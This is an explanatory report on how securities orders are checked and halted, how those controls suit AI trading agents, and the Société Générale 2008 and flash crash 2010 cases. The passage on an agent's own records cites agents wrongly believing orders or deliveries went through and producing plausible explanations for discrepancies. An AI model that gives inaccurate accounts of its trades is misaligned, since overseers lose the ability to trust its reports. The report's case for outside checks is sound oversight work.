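# AI agents in securities trading: the risks of autonomous order execution and the controls on it

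## How a securities order is placed, checked and settled

Securities are tradable financial claims such as shares, bonds and options, and an order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of one. People once wrote orders on paper and passed them on by telephone. During the 2000s, trading algorithms, which are programs that place orders by rules fixed in advance, took over much of this work. *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010), a research letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, cites an estimate that they accounted for 30% of US share trading in 2005 and about 70% in 2009.

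An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and using tools; in trading, one of those tools places orders. In 2026 several retail brokers opened customer accounts to such agents, which can buy and sell without a person approving each order. Markets already had controls against mistaken and unauthorised orders. Some are automatic, and others require a person to read, compare or sign something. How well each control works for AI agents depends largely on when it acts in the life of an order.

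### From the decision to the exchange

Suppose a customer uses her broker's app at 10:00 on a Tuesday morning to order 100 shares at $20 each. The broker's computers check the order and send it to an exchange or to a market maker, a firm that trades with customers from its own account. At the exchange, a computer called the matching engine pairs her order with someone else's order to sell. All this usually takes less than a second. In 1975, a retail order took between several minutes and an hour just to travel from the branch office to the exchange floor, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), quoted in *The Need For Speed*, a paper by the think tank Third Way.

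The first controls that can stop an order are inside the firm that enters it. Under maker-checker approval, one person enters a transaction and a different person must approve it before it takes effect. Approval takes seconds if the second person is at her desk, but it can take hours if she is not. Banks and funds use maker-checker approval, at least for large or unusual transactions, while a customer trading her own money has no checker.

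Next, the order goes through pre-trade limits, which are automatic checks that reject it before it reaches the market if it exceeds a set size, price, position or credit limit. The trading firm, the broker and the exchange can each run these checks. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), published by the futures industry's trade body, FIA, describes the common types. A maximum order size catches typing errors, such as entering 100,000 shares instead of 100. A price tolerance rejects an order priced too far from the current market. A position limit caps the quantity of a security that an account can build up during the day, whether held or owed. FIA recommends that this limit count orders still waiting in the market as well as those already filled, because a waiting order may fill at any moment. It also recommends that systems refuse orders in any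 instrument that has no size limit set.

Such a check takes a tiny fraction of a second, but some trading firms have considered even that too long. Most of the firms that build their own systems told researchers for the Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) that they ran fewer checks on some strategies to save time. The futures broker MF Global had removed trade limits for the same reason before a rogue trader cost it $141.5 million in February 2008.

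An order that breaches a limit can trigger a hard block, which the person or agent entering the order cannot override, or a soft block, which is a warning they can override. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the self-regulatory body for US brokers, lists training traders on when to release soft-blocked orders among its good practices. A trader can release such an order as quickly as they can click, and the soft block stops only the orders that the trader agrees are wrong.

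### While trading is under way

Two further controls can interrupt orders after they are placed. A kill switch cancels open orders and stops new ones from an account, a program or a firm, but it cannot undo completed trades. It works immediately once triggered, though the person who has to decide to use it may be slow. FIA describes it as a last resort that rests on a qualitative decision, and suggests that it may be redundant where every level of the market has adequate pre-trade limits. Exchanges also offer cancel-on-disconnect, which automatically cancels a firm's waiting orders when its connection drops, but does not stop a program that malfunctions while still connected.

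A trading pause is a halt that an exchange imposes automatically on a security, or on the whole market, after a large price move. For single US stocks, the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) rule keeps a stock's price within a moving band and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. An earlier pause, in March 2012, stopped trading in Apple shares for five minutes after a software fault at the exchange BATS pushed them down 9%. Price moves trigger pauses regardless of who causes them, so a faulty program that buys slowly or spreads its orders over many stocks may never set one off. One exchange told Chicago Fed researchers in 2012 that it could detect a runaway algorithm with a large effect on prices, but not one that added to its positions gradually.

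### Confirmation and settlement

Tuesday's trade binds both sides as soon as the matching engine pairs their orders, but cash and shares change hands only the next day. If the buyer is a fund rather than a private customer, the broker first confirms the details and the investment manager affirms them, meaning that it agrees they are right. According to *Trade Settlement*, from DTCC, the company that clears and settles most US securities trades, all affirmations should be in by 9 pm Eastern Time on the trade date, although more expensive routes stay open until 3:20 pm the next day. The clearing house then posts final balances to its members at 3:45 pm and completes settlement at 4:30 pm, according to DTCC's *NSCC Schedule of Trade Processing*. An order that filled in under a second at 10:00 on Tuesday thus settles about thirty hours later.

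The buyer has no general right to cancel the trade during those thirty hours. Exchanges have policies for cancelling clearly erroneous trades, but a purchase that looks sensible does not qualify just because nobody wanted it.

The interval does allow reconciliation, in which a firm compares its own record of trades and positions with an independent record and explains every difference. The records can arrive quickly. Exchanges send firms "drop copies", which are reports of their filled orders, and the Chicago Fed found in 2012 that some exchanges delivered them within microseconds while others took hours or waited until the end of the day. Explaining a difference takes longer because one person usually has to ask another about it.

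A change freeze acts before any order exists. During the freeze, which can last for days or weeks, a firm allows only approved emergency changes to its live software.

### Three controls that keep office hours

Approval, reconciliation and the change freeze all took their rhythm from people working at desks.

Until about 2002, according to the Chicago Fed, clerks in most US markets took orders by telephone, wrote them out and passed them on for execution, confirmation and settlement. At each step, someone who knew roughly where the market was trading checked the order for mistakes. This took almost no extra work because a person had to handle the ticket anyway. Maker-checker approval makes this check a formal requirement, but it still depends on orders arriving slowly enough for a person to read them.

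Reconciling trades after the close made sense because the day's record was complete only then, and the firm had until settlement to correct any errors. The United States moved to next-day settlement on 28 May 2024, which cut the time for dealing with mismatched trades from a full day to about five hours, according to DTCC's *T+1 Affirmation Report*. That is little time for a back office, and a program that sends an order every second would send 18,000 orders in it.

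The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined more than one million changes that a sample of financial firms made to live systems in 2019, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Morgan Lewis' *FCA Publishes Report on Implementing Technology Change* (2021) reports that most firms changed their core systems between once a month and once a quarter, and that the internal boards that review changes approved over 90% of the major ones. That approval rate could reflect careful preparation or weak checks, but the FCA then recommended a more thorough review of risk, which suggests that it leaned towards the second explanation.

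The FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* found that frequent releases can help firms reduce both the likelihood and the impact of incidents, which complicates the case for freezing changes. This is a correlation, and better-run firms may release more often. Still, a freeze only postpones changes, and releasing them all on one day makes that day riskier. Rushing changes is also dangerous. A few trading firms told the Chicago Fed that they adjusted old code and had it trading within minutes, and at one firm the fix for a runaway algorithm contained the bug that caused another. Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release.

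### Trading algorithms and AI agents

Runaway algorithms were common well before language models. Two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms the Chicago Fed interviewed had experienced at least one. But a trading algorithm follows fixed rules, so its faults are repeatable, though they may be hard to find. If it buys when one average price crosses another, a tester can run it on last year's prices, see exactly what it would have done, and get the same result by repeating the test.

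AI agents, by contrast, plan, decide and act without predefined rules, according to Greg Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, an article on what FINRA has observed at its member firms. *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues' (2026) survey of 185 studies, describes the work as a loop in which the agent takes in market information, stores what has happened before, reasons about what to do, places the trade and adjusts to the result. The model has to interpret its input, which can be a news story, a company filing or a customer's instruction. If a customer says to "keep it cautious", the model has to work out how many shares that means, because no one has defined it in advance.

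An agent may also act differently on the same input. Language models generate text partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. Even at temperature zero, where the output should be fixed, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct answers in about 24% of exact repeats with gpt-4o-mini and about 9% with llama3.1-8b. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. These models are small and the test compared wording, so the figures are not rates of wrong trades. Different wording often leads to the same result. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on writing test cases for software specifications, and its success rate stayed close to 96% each time. However, the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 specifications. In trading, such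 a change could mean an order for a different quantity or a different stock.

Small changes to the software around a model can affect an agent's behaviour as much as randomness in the model's output. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) followed two live fleets of trading agents for six months and found that this software shaped their behaviour more than the model's reasoning did. The way the software displayed market data altered what the agents selected by a factor of 1.75. An engineer who tidies up a data display is unlikely to think of it as a change of trading strategy, and a change freeze that covers only the trading code would not prevent it.

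A customer can write "never hold more than $5,000 of one stock" into an agent's instructions, and the language model will probably comply most of the time. If the broker's code rejects any order that would exceed this limit, compliance no longer depends on the model. This is a control outside the model, meaning a check that is enforced by code or by the broker and that the model cannot change or bypass. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined the published code of seven academic trading agents and found no stop-loss or position limit outside the model in any of them. None of the seven had code for sending orders to a broker either, so anyone who uses one of these designs to trade has to add both the order-sending code and the controls.

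### What "faster than supervisors" means

AI agents are extremely slow compared with other automated traders. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, a widely used open-source design in which several model-driven "analysts" debate before a "trader" acts. In its fastest configuration, it took a median of more than 240 seconds per decision over five runs. They cite figures from the literature of under 0.1 seconds for conventional algorithmic trading and under 0.0001 seconds for high-frequency trading. An agent that makes a single call to a model should be much quicker than TradingAgents but would still be slower than these algorithms.

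The old complaint that pre-trade limits slow down orders doesn't apply to a program that has taken four minutes to decide on an order, because the check takes a fraction of a millisecond.

If reading an order properly takes 20 seconds, one reviewer doing nothing else could keep up with twelve agents that each produce an order every 240 seconds. But Robinhood, one of the brokers that admit agents, had reported more than 150,000 agentic accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. If each of those accounts placed an order every 240 seconds, together they would send 625 orders a second, and reading them would occupy 12,500 people at a time. The true rate is almost certainly far lower, since most accounts will be idle at any given moment, but it would have to be hundreds of times lower for a review team of ordinary size to cope.

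Agents also run without breaks, through lunch and into the evening sessions that some brokers offer, when the supervisor has gone home. Unless the broker holds an order for approval, it goes to the market as soon as the agent calls the tool. So even an agent that is slower than the other machines in the market can trade before anyone has examined its orders.

### How much can go wrong before trading stops

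A simple formula turns these delays into money:

**exposure when trading stops = orders per second × average order value × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)**

Exposure here means the total value of the unwanted trades, assuming orders keep coming at a steady rate and all fill. Any limit enforced in code caps this exposure. The loss is usually a fraction of the exposure, depending on how far the price moves before the firm can sell what it bought.

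The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which required brokers to check orders before sending them on, gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million, not counting those sent while someone decides what to do and stops it. Each order is worth only $6,000, so a maximum order size would let them all through, and the broker needs a limit on their combined value to stop them.

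Detecting the problem is often the longest part of the delay in stopping unintended trading. The Chicago Fed recounted in 2010 that an employee at a US trading firm, who had no involvement with algorithms, switched one on in 2003. The firm was insolvent 16 seconds later but took 47 minutes to find out, so a kill switch within reach would have made no difference.

In a hypothetical case, an investment adviser runs 240 AI agents, one for each client account. Each agent takes 240 seconds to decide and then places one $1,500 order. Their cycles are staggered, so the firm sends one order a second. A faulty data feed then makes one stock look cheap, and every agent starts buying it.

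With a human stop, the supervisor notices after 10 minutes. She spends 4 minutes calling a colleague to confirm that the buying is unintentional, and 1 minute finding and operating the kill switch. The exposure over those 900 seconds is 1 × $1,500 × 900, or $1.35 million. If she had noticed after 5 minutes, it would still have been $900,000.

With an automatic limit, the broker's code blocks any order that would take the adviser's accounts above a combined $150,000 of any one stock, counting orders that have not yet filled. The hundredth order reaches the limit after 100 seconds and the code rejects the next one, so the exposure stays at $150,000 whether or not the supervisor is at her desk.

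That result depended mostly on applying the limit across all the adviser's accounts. If the broker had instead limited each account to $5,000 of the stock, which sounds stricter, the code would have accepted three orders per account, totaling $4,500, before rejecting a fourth. Across 240 accounts that comes to $1.08 million, not much better than the supervisor achieved by telephone, and no account would have exceeded its limit.

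## Société Générale, 2008: daily checks and concealed positions

In January 2008 a trading desk at the French bank Société Générale had a limit of €125 million on its net position, which is what remains after purchases and sales offset each other. By 18 January one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up an unauthorised position of €49 billion, almost 400 times the limit. The desk's risk figures did not show it because he had entered fictitious trades that appeared to offset the real ones.

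The fullest account is Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the report of the bank's internal investigators. The accounting firm PwC (2008) reviewed the failed controls for a committee of the bank's board, but it started from the investigators' facts, so it does not confirm them independently. France's banking regulator, the Commission bancaire, made its own inquiry and published its decision in the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008). The regulator reprimanded the bank and fined it €4 million on 4 July 2008, according to a Reuters report in Hürriyet, *French bank body fines SocGen over Kerviel* (2008).

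These accounts conflict on what Kerviel's superiors knew. According to Mediapart, Kerviel admitted the fictitious positions but insisted that his superiors knew of his excesses, which they denied. The bank's investigators sided with the superiors. The regulator did not settle the question. Its decision concerns failures of internal control and, as Revue Banque points out, does not rule on whether the trades were fraudulent.

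### A position that grew between checks

Kerviel's job was to sell turbo warrants, which let customers bet on a share or an index partly with the bank's money, and to hedge each sale by buying the underlying asset. Done properly, hedging leaves the bank with little exposure to market direction. Kerviel also bet on that direction, mostly through index futures, contracts to buy or sell the value of a share index at a later date.

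Kerviel started with small positions. In July 2005 his manager found an uncovered position of about €10 million in shares of the insurer Allianz and reprimanded him informally, but missed the fictitious trades. That manager resigned in January 2007, and for two and a half months nobody directly supervised the desk. Kerviel signed off the March earnings of his own main portfolio. His futures position grew from about €850 million on 24 January 2007 to €5.6 billion at the end of March and €28 billion at the end of June. He closed it in August, built another of €30 billion by the end of October, and closed that too by the end of the year, with a hidden profit for 2007 of about €1.5 billion. He built the €49 billion position in the first weeks of 2008. The bank sold it between 21 and 23 January at a loss of €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after deducting the earlier profit.

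The bank had several checks meant to prevent a position of that size, but they ran at different times. A trade counted in the desk's risk figures as soon as someone typed it in. Confirmation, in which the bank asks the other party to agree the details of a trade, happened later, and for some kinds of trade it took weeks or never happened. Staff reviewed certain accounting adjustments only at the end of the month, and compared accounts with other companies in the group monthly. Kerviel could enter a trade in seconds and cancel it before the next check was due.

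The buyer of a futures contract pays a deposit, called initial margin, and then pays or receives cash daily as the price moves. Fictitious trades generate no such payments, so the cash paid and received reflected Kerviel's real position. But each day the back office paid one combined sum for all the bank's traders and checked only that the total was right. Société Générale's investigators found that Kerviel's main portfolio had accounted for about a quarter of his division's net deposits at the Frankfurt office of Fimat, the group's futures broker, since April 2007, and for up to 60% in early November. Fimat sent a breakdown by account every day, but the team that received it never analysed it and did not know that one of the accounts served only Kerviel's portfolio.

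### How reconciliation works

Suppose a trader buys 1,000 futures contracts and then enters a fictitious sale of 1,000. The firm's own records now show a position of zero. The clearer, the company that guarantees and settles the contracts, has a record of only the purchase, so its statement shows a position of 1,000. Reconciliation compares the two figures for each contract and account. The difference of 1,000 is called a break.

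Most breaks have innocent causes. A trade may reach one system after the cut-off time, or someone may book it to the wrong account. An operations employee who does not work for the trader has to find the cause and correct whichever record is wrong. She needs evidence from the exchange, the clearer or the counterparty. If she asks the trader and types in his answer, the two records will agree again even if his answer is false.

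The second record must come from outside the trading desk for the same reason. The bank's risk reports, profit figures and position reports all drew on trades that Kerviel had entered, so comparing them mostly tested whether the software had copied his entries correctly. The outside record can come from within the same corporate group. Fimat belonged to the same group as the trading desk, but its account breakdown would still have been a useful check because Kerviel could not edit it.

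After the discovery, the investigators ran the comparison that would have caught him. For each type of futures contract, they compared the net position at the depositary, the institution that holds positions on the bank's behalf, with the net position in the traders' software. The two agreed for 31 December 2007, by which time he had closed his index futures. For 18 January 2008, the comparison exposed 24 fictitious trades. The investigators could not finish the same exercise for shares because the bank's share records already contained too many unexplained differences, and such a backlog makes new differences harder to detect.

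### Net limits and separated duties

The €125 million limit applied to the net position, and a fictitious sale reduces a net position as effectively as a real one. A gross limit adds up the sizes of all positions without letting sales cancel purchases:

**net position = purchases − sales; gross position = purchases + sales**

In the example above, the net position is zero and the gross position is 2,000 contracts. Under a gross limit, each fictitious offset would have brought Kerviel closer to the limit.

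The bank argued that net limits are suitable for monitoring market risk. The Commission bancaire accepted that they can be, but objected that they do not identify very large transactions, which commit the bank even when they appear to offset each other. It criticised the absence of limits on gross and intraday positions. A drawback of gross limits is that they must be set high for desks that routinely hedge, because those desks legitimately hold large offsetting positions. A net limit would also have worked if the bank had calculated it from the clearer's records.

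Even the limit that existed was closer to a soft block than a hard one. The regulator found many breaches and concluded that staff treated limits as warnings. In October 2007, when Kerviel's concealed futures position was approaching €30 billion, the risk department reported by email that the desk was €10 million over its limit because of some overnight share positions. Kerviel answered the email himself, and his manager did not look into the cause.

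Separation of duties was supposed to make up for such weaknesses. The front office trades, the middle office checks positions and profits, and the back office confirms trades and makes payments. This gives the whole record of a trader's business to people who do not depend on him, whereas maker-checker approval has a second person approve a single transaction. Kerviel's trading assistant formally belonged to the operations division, but the regulator found that the assistants lacked the independence they needed. Kerviel's assistant entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. Société Générale's investigators suspected collusion, but they could not question the assistant during the criminal inquiry and left the matter to the courts.

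The software further undermined the separation because traders on the desk could create, change and delete trades in the system their controllers relied on. The bank already had a project to remove those rights, but it was not due to reach this desk until sometime in 2008.

### Seventy-four alerts

The investigators counted 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades between June 2006 and January 2008. They defined an alert as any email exchange in which a control department raised an anomaly. They linked 39 of the alerts directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other 10. The table groups the alerts by the check that raised them.

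| Check | Alerts | How staff dealt with them |
|---|---|---|
| Market risk and its limits | 25 | Blamed recurring faults in recording trades, notified Kerviel and his superiors, and made sure the figures returned to normal |
| Front-office against back-office records, and checks on trade entry | 16 | Followed procedure without testing Kerviel's answers or telling their own superiors |
| Traders' results against the accounts | 13 | Accepted his explanations and corrections, including improbable ones; managers who heard of the problem did not react |
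| Large changes in account balances | 7 | Checked only that internal management data explained the balances |
| Accounts with other group companies | 5 | Accepted that someone had named the wrong counterparty |
| Back-office reconciliation and settlement | 4 | Accepted a promised cancellation, a correction without proof or an unsupported explanation |
| Exposure to a single counterparty | 2 | Passed on the alert to a support team, which did not try to understand his explanation |
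| Brokers' commissions | 1 | Checked that the sums matched the invoices |
| Regulatory capital | 1 | Kept asking, which led to the discovery |

Kerviel raised the alert about commissions himself, because he thought his desk's bill was too high.

The seventy-four alerts came over about nineteen months, roughly one a week, from a dozen or so checks. They look damning together, but no one at the time had them in a single list. The control teams were organised by product, and the Commission bancaire noted that the bank had no way to identify a trader who generated an unusual number of anomalies. How much Kerviel would have stood out depends on how many alerts with innocent causes his colleagues generated, which may have been a lot on a fast-growing desk.

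PwC found that staff made a more basic error when they confused resolving a discrepancy with checking that the explanation for it was true. Cancelling a suspicious trade removes the discrepancy at once, so Kerviel must have seemed helpful to an employee whose task was to clear a list of discrepancies. He also backed up his answers with forged emails seven times.

The alert that exposed Kerviel was nearly dismissed like earlier ones. On Monday 7 January 2008, risk staff saw an enormous exposure to one counterparty and suspected an error. A member of the support team asked Kerviel about it the next day and later admitted that she had not understood his answer. He cancelled the eight trades behind the figure on 9 January, and on 10 January the risk department considered the matter closed.

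But the finance department calculated the bank's regulatory capital from a copy of the data it had received on 8 January, before the cancellation. On 15 January that calculation still included the eight trades, and the bank appeared to need far more capital than expected. On Saturday 19 January, after days of emails and meetings, the bank called the counterparty that Kerviel had named and learned that the transaction was fictitious.

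Kerviel built a position of €49 billion in 13 trading days, from 2 to 18 January. Nine of those days came after the first alert. If the position grew evenly, by about €3.8 billion a day, a phone call to the counterparty on the evening of 7 January would have stopped him when the position was some €34 billion smaller.

Société Générale's *Report of the Board of Directors to the General Shareholders Meeting* (2008) lists the changes the bank made to its controls. The bank introduced limits on the full value of positions and transactions, checks on cancelled and modified trades, and stronger confirmation procedures for the kinds of trade that had previously escaped confirmation. It also planned better reconciliation with depositaries. Nearly 200 people worked on the programme, which was expected to cost more than €100 million over two years, at least 25 times the fine.

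### What has become faster since

The United States has moved to next-day settlement, and the EU, the UK and Switzerland plan to follow on 11 October 2027. A trade that exists in only one firm's books fails to settle, so a shorter cycle exposes some false records sooner. A shorter cycle would have made little difference to Kerviel's largest positions, which were futures. Cash already changed hands on them every day, but the bank did not check whose trades the cash was for.

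The exchanges' drop copies of filled orders, which the trader does not produce, matter more here. A firm that receives them promptly can recalculate each account's position after every trade and compare it with its own books throughout the day. EU rules already require algorithmic trading firms to reconcile their logs with outside records. But an exchange's drop copy covers only trades on that exchange. If someone books a private trade with another bank, the exchange has no record of it, whether it is real or invented, and only the other bank can confirm it.

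Continuous reconciliation can detect a false or missing record and limit how much trading takes place before someone responds. Suppose an AI agent places a $1,500 order and the broker fills it, but the confirmation is lost. The agent treats the order as failed and tries again at its next decision, 240 seconds later. If the fault recurs all day, the agent will place about 97 orders worth some $146,000 during the six and a half hours of a US trading session, and a check after the close will find them only after all of them have been placed. If code checks the records every minute and suspends the account when it finds a mismatch, it will stop the agent after the first order.

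The account still owns the shares from that first order. Reconciliation starts after a trade, so it cannot prevent the trade, and finding the break does not entitle the firm to reverse the trade. The firm has to sell at whatever price the market offers, as Société Générale did over three days in January 2008.

### An AI agent's account of its own holdings

An AI agent usually keeps a record of its actions, in its notes or session transcript. This record is useful to the agent but cannot serve as an independent record, because the model that chose the trades also wrote it.

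An agent's record can be wrong even if the agent is not dishonest. Vending-Bench, a 2025 test from the company Andon Labs, puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending-machine business. In some runs, the agent assumed that goods had arrived because the promised delivery date had come, then tried to stock the machine with products it did not have. The models in that test are old, and newer ones may make this mistake less often. A trading agent could make the same kind of mistake by assuming that an order was filled because it sent the order, or by forgetting that an earlier order is still open.

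To make the comparison reliable, the order-sending tool should log each order as it sends it, and a separate program should fetch the fills and positions directly from the broker. Neither record should pass through the model before the comparison, and the agent should not have permission to edit either one. Asking a second agent to review the first one's notes adds no outside information, so both agents will miss any purchase the notes omit.

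The agent also should not be able to clear a break by explaining it. Language models readily produce plausible explanations, and Société Générale's staff closed alerts after accepting explanations they did not understand. The comparison program can hold new orders until the broker's record accounts for the difference or a person has checked it with the broker.

These checks protect the accuracy of the records, but an agent can make terrible trades that are recorded accurately. When the 240 agents in the earlier example bought the same stock because of a faulty data feed, each purchase would have matched the broker's record, so reconciliation would have found no discrepancy.

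## The flash crash of 6 May 2010 and automatic trading pauses

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the US fund manager Waddell & Reed began selling $4.1 billion of stock index futures to protect its funds against a fall in share prices. The order was genuine, so reconciliation would not have revealed a problem. Thirteen minutes after the selling began, US share prices were plunging in what traders call the flash crash, but by about 3 pm they had regained most of the loss.

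The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). It attributes the crash to a large, badly designed order in a market already short of buyers. Most later research supports that account, but researchers still disagree about what stopped the fall.

### An order that set its pace by volume

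Waddell & Reed set out to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index that trade only electronically. Each was worth about $55,000. Share prices had been falling all day on fears about government debt in Europe, and many buyers were holding back.

The firm started a trading algorithm at 2:32 pm. Each minute, the algorithm aimed to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute. It had no minimum price and no minimum time to finish. On a quiet day, this rule keeps an order small relative to the market. But volume also rises when traders panic, and some of the volume that afternoon came from the algorithm's own sales, as other firms bought its contracts and quickly resold them.

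*Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013) describes this loop with a formula. A simplified version for the 9% rule is:

**next minute's sales = 0.09 × (other volume + N × this minute's sales)**

Here N is the number of contracts traded for each one the algorithm sells. If other volume is steady at 10,000 contracts a minute, the algorithm settles at about 990 contracts a minute when N is 1 and about 1,960 when N is 6. When N is above about 11, its sales grow every minute until the order is complete. The real algorithm averaged about 2,700 contracts a minute up to 2:45 pm, but other traders were also selling more, so N cannot be calculated from this figure.

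Waddell & Reed had sold as many contracts in one day before. According to the CFTC and SEC, it used manual trading that time, along with algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume, and needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, compared with 20 minutes for 75,000 on 6 May. A minimum price in the algorithm's instructions would have stopped the sales once the market fell below it, even if nobody at the firm had been watching.

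### The buyers withdraw

The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* recounts that they built up a position of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44 pm. The CFTC and SEC found that in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The algorithm responded to this volume by selling more, although hardly anyone was buying contracts to hold.

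By 2:45:28, the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in thirteen minutes, and buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-minis trade, automatically stopped matching orders for five seconds. Its Stop Logic function does this when stop orders, instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, could trigger one another. Trading reopened at 1056.75, according to testimony to the US Senate from the exchange's owner (Duffy, 2010). Within three minutes the price had risen more than 40 points.

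In the stock market, no pause covered an individual share on every exchange at once. A market-wide halt required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which fell about 9%. Many automated traders had switched off when prices moved beyond their own safety limits. Market makers had to quote prices at all times, and some did so with "stub quotes" on which they never expected to trade, such as an offer to buy at one cent. Once the other buy orders ran out, customers' sell orders were matched with the stub quotes. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) report in *The Flash Crash* that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 pm to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. A share of Apple sold for almost $100,000.

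### The dispute over the cause

Waddell & Reed replied that its order was only about 1% of the day's E-mini trading and that the market normally absorbed such orders easily, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. But that share is a poor measure of the effect of selling 35,000 contracts in thirteen minutes while buyers were leaving.

Many commentators blamed high-frequency trading instead. For *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used regulators' records that identify the account behind each trade. In the 2014 version, they concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at a price before slower traders could. In the abstract of the 2017 version, they reported more cautiously that these firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. The CFTC and SEC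 had drawn on an early version of this research, so it does not independently confirm the official account.

In 2015 the US government alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them. He pleaded guilty to spoofing the following year. Aldrich and colleagues reconstructed the queue of E-mini orders to the millisecond and found that orders as far from the market price as his had almost no effect on later prices. They consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, but they cannot rule it out, because some firm's algorithm may have reacted to his orders and outsiders do not know how those algorithms worked.

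In a third paper, *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) suggest that arbitrage between the futures and stock markets broke down first. Normally, when E-minis become cheaper than SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell SPY. This gives a seller of futures access to buyers in the stock market. Just before the crash the two prices drifted apart, which left Waddell & Reed dependent on the buyers in one market. Yueshen writes in *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* (INSEAD Knowledge) that this cost the firm an estimated $98.6 million to $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the value of its order. This explanation fits the regulators' account, since a large sell order pushes prices down further when fewer buyers can reach it.

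### Cancelling trades after the close

Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' 2:40 pm prices. Many came from retail customers. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel these trades under their rules on clearly erroneous transactions.

Suppose a share traded at $40 at 2:40 pm. The 60% threshold for cancelling trades was then $16. If a customer's stop order sold 100 shares at $15.90, the sale was cancelled and the customer got the shares back. A sale at $16.50 stood, and the customer lost $2,350 compared with the 2:40 pm price.

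Cancellation can also hurt traders who did nothing wrong. Someone who bought 100 of these shares at $15.90 and resold them at $30 seemed to have made $1,410. The exchange cancelled the purchase, but the sale stood because $30 was only 25% below the earlier price. The trader now owed 100 shares and had to buy them at about $40, for a loss of about $1,000.

The exchanges chose the threshold for cancelling trades that evening, so nobody trading at 2:47 pm could have known it. The CFTC and SEC reported that such uncertainty makes firms less willing to trade. A firm that buys during a crash helps to end it, but has less reason to buy if its purchases may be cancelled while its sales stand. In September 2010, the SEC approved clearer thresholds that were set in advance.

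The delay would also matter for AI agents. An agent that decides every 240 seconds would have made about 18 more decisions between 2:47 pm and the close, all based on holdings that the exchange was about to change.

### How Limit Up-Limit Down works

It would be better to prevent absurd trades in the first place. The SEC approved LULD on 31 May 2012 for this purpose, according to FINRA's *Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan*. It replaced a simpler pause for individual stocks, which started only after the price had already moved too far. For a large company's stock that has been trading at around $25, LULD works as follows:

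1. **Reference price.** The data processors that combine quotes from all the exchanges average the prices of the last five minutes' trades, which gives $25. At the start of the day they use the opening price. To keep the reference price from jumping about, they replace it only if the new average differs by at least 1% and the old one has stood for at least 30 seconds, as CertFuel, a publisher of exam guides for brokers, explains.
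2. **Bands.** The processors set limits 5% either side of the reference price, at $23.75 and $26.25. Most smaller companies' stocks have bands of 10%, and very cheap stocks have wider ones. No trade may take place outside the bands.
3. **Time at the band.** If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell falls to $23.75, the stock enters a "limit state". Buyers have 15 seconds to take all the shares on offer at that price, or sellers to withdraw them. If either happens, trading continues.
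4. **Pause.** Otherwise the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause, which the LULD Plan's website says it may extend by another five minutes. The exchange then collects orders and reopens the stock at a single price in an auction.

An SEC order in the Federal Register (2013) explains that the bands block trades at prices caused by mistakes or a brief shortage of buyers, while the pause allows for the possibility that the stock really is worth much less than it was five minutes earlier. If LULD had existed in 2010, Accenture could not have traded at one cent at 2:49 pm.

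Market-wide circuit breakers halt trading in all US stocks only when the S&P 500 falls by a set percentage from its previous close. A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first two levels do not apply from 3:25 pm onward.

### August 2015 and March 2020

LULD's hardest test came on 24 August 2015, when share prices plunged at the opening after a sharp fall in China. LULD halted trading 1,278 times in 471 securities that day, an average of 2.7 halts per security, according to an SEC research note. Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade as a single share. The S&P 500 fell by little more than 5% in early trading, which was not enough to trigger the market-wide halt.

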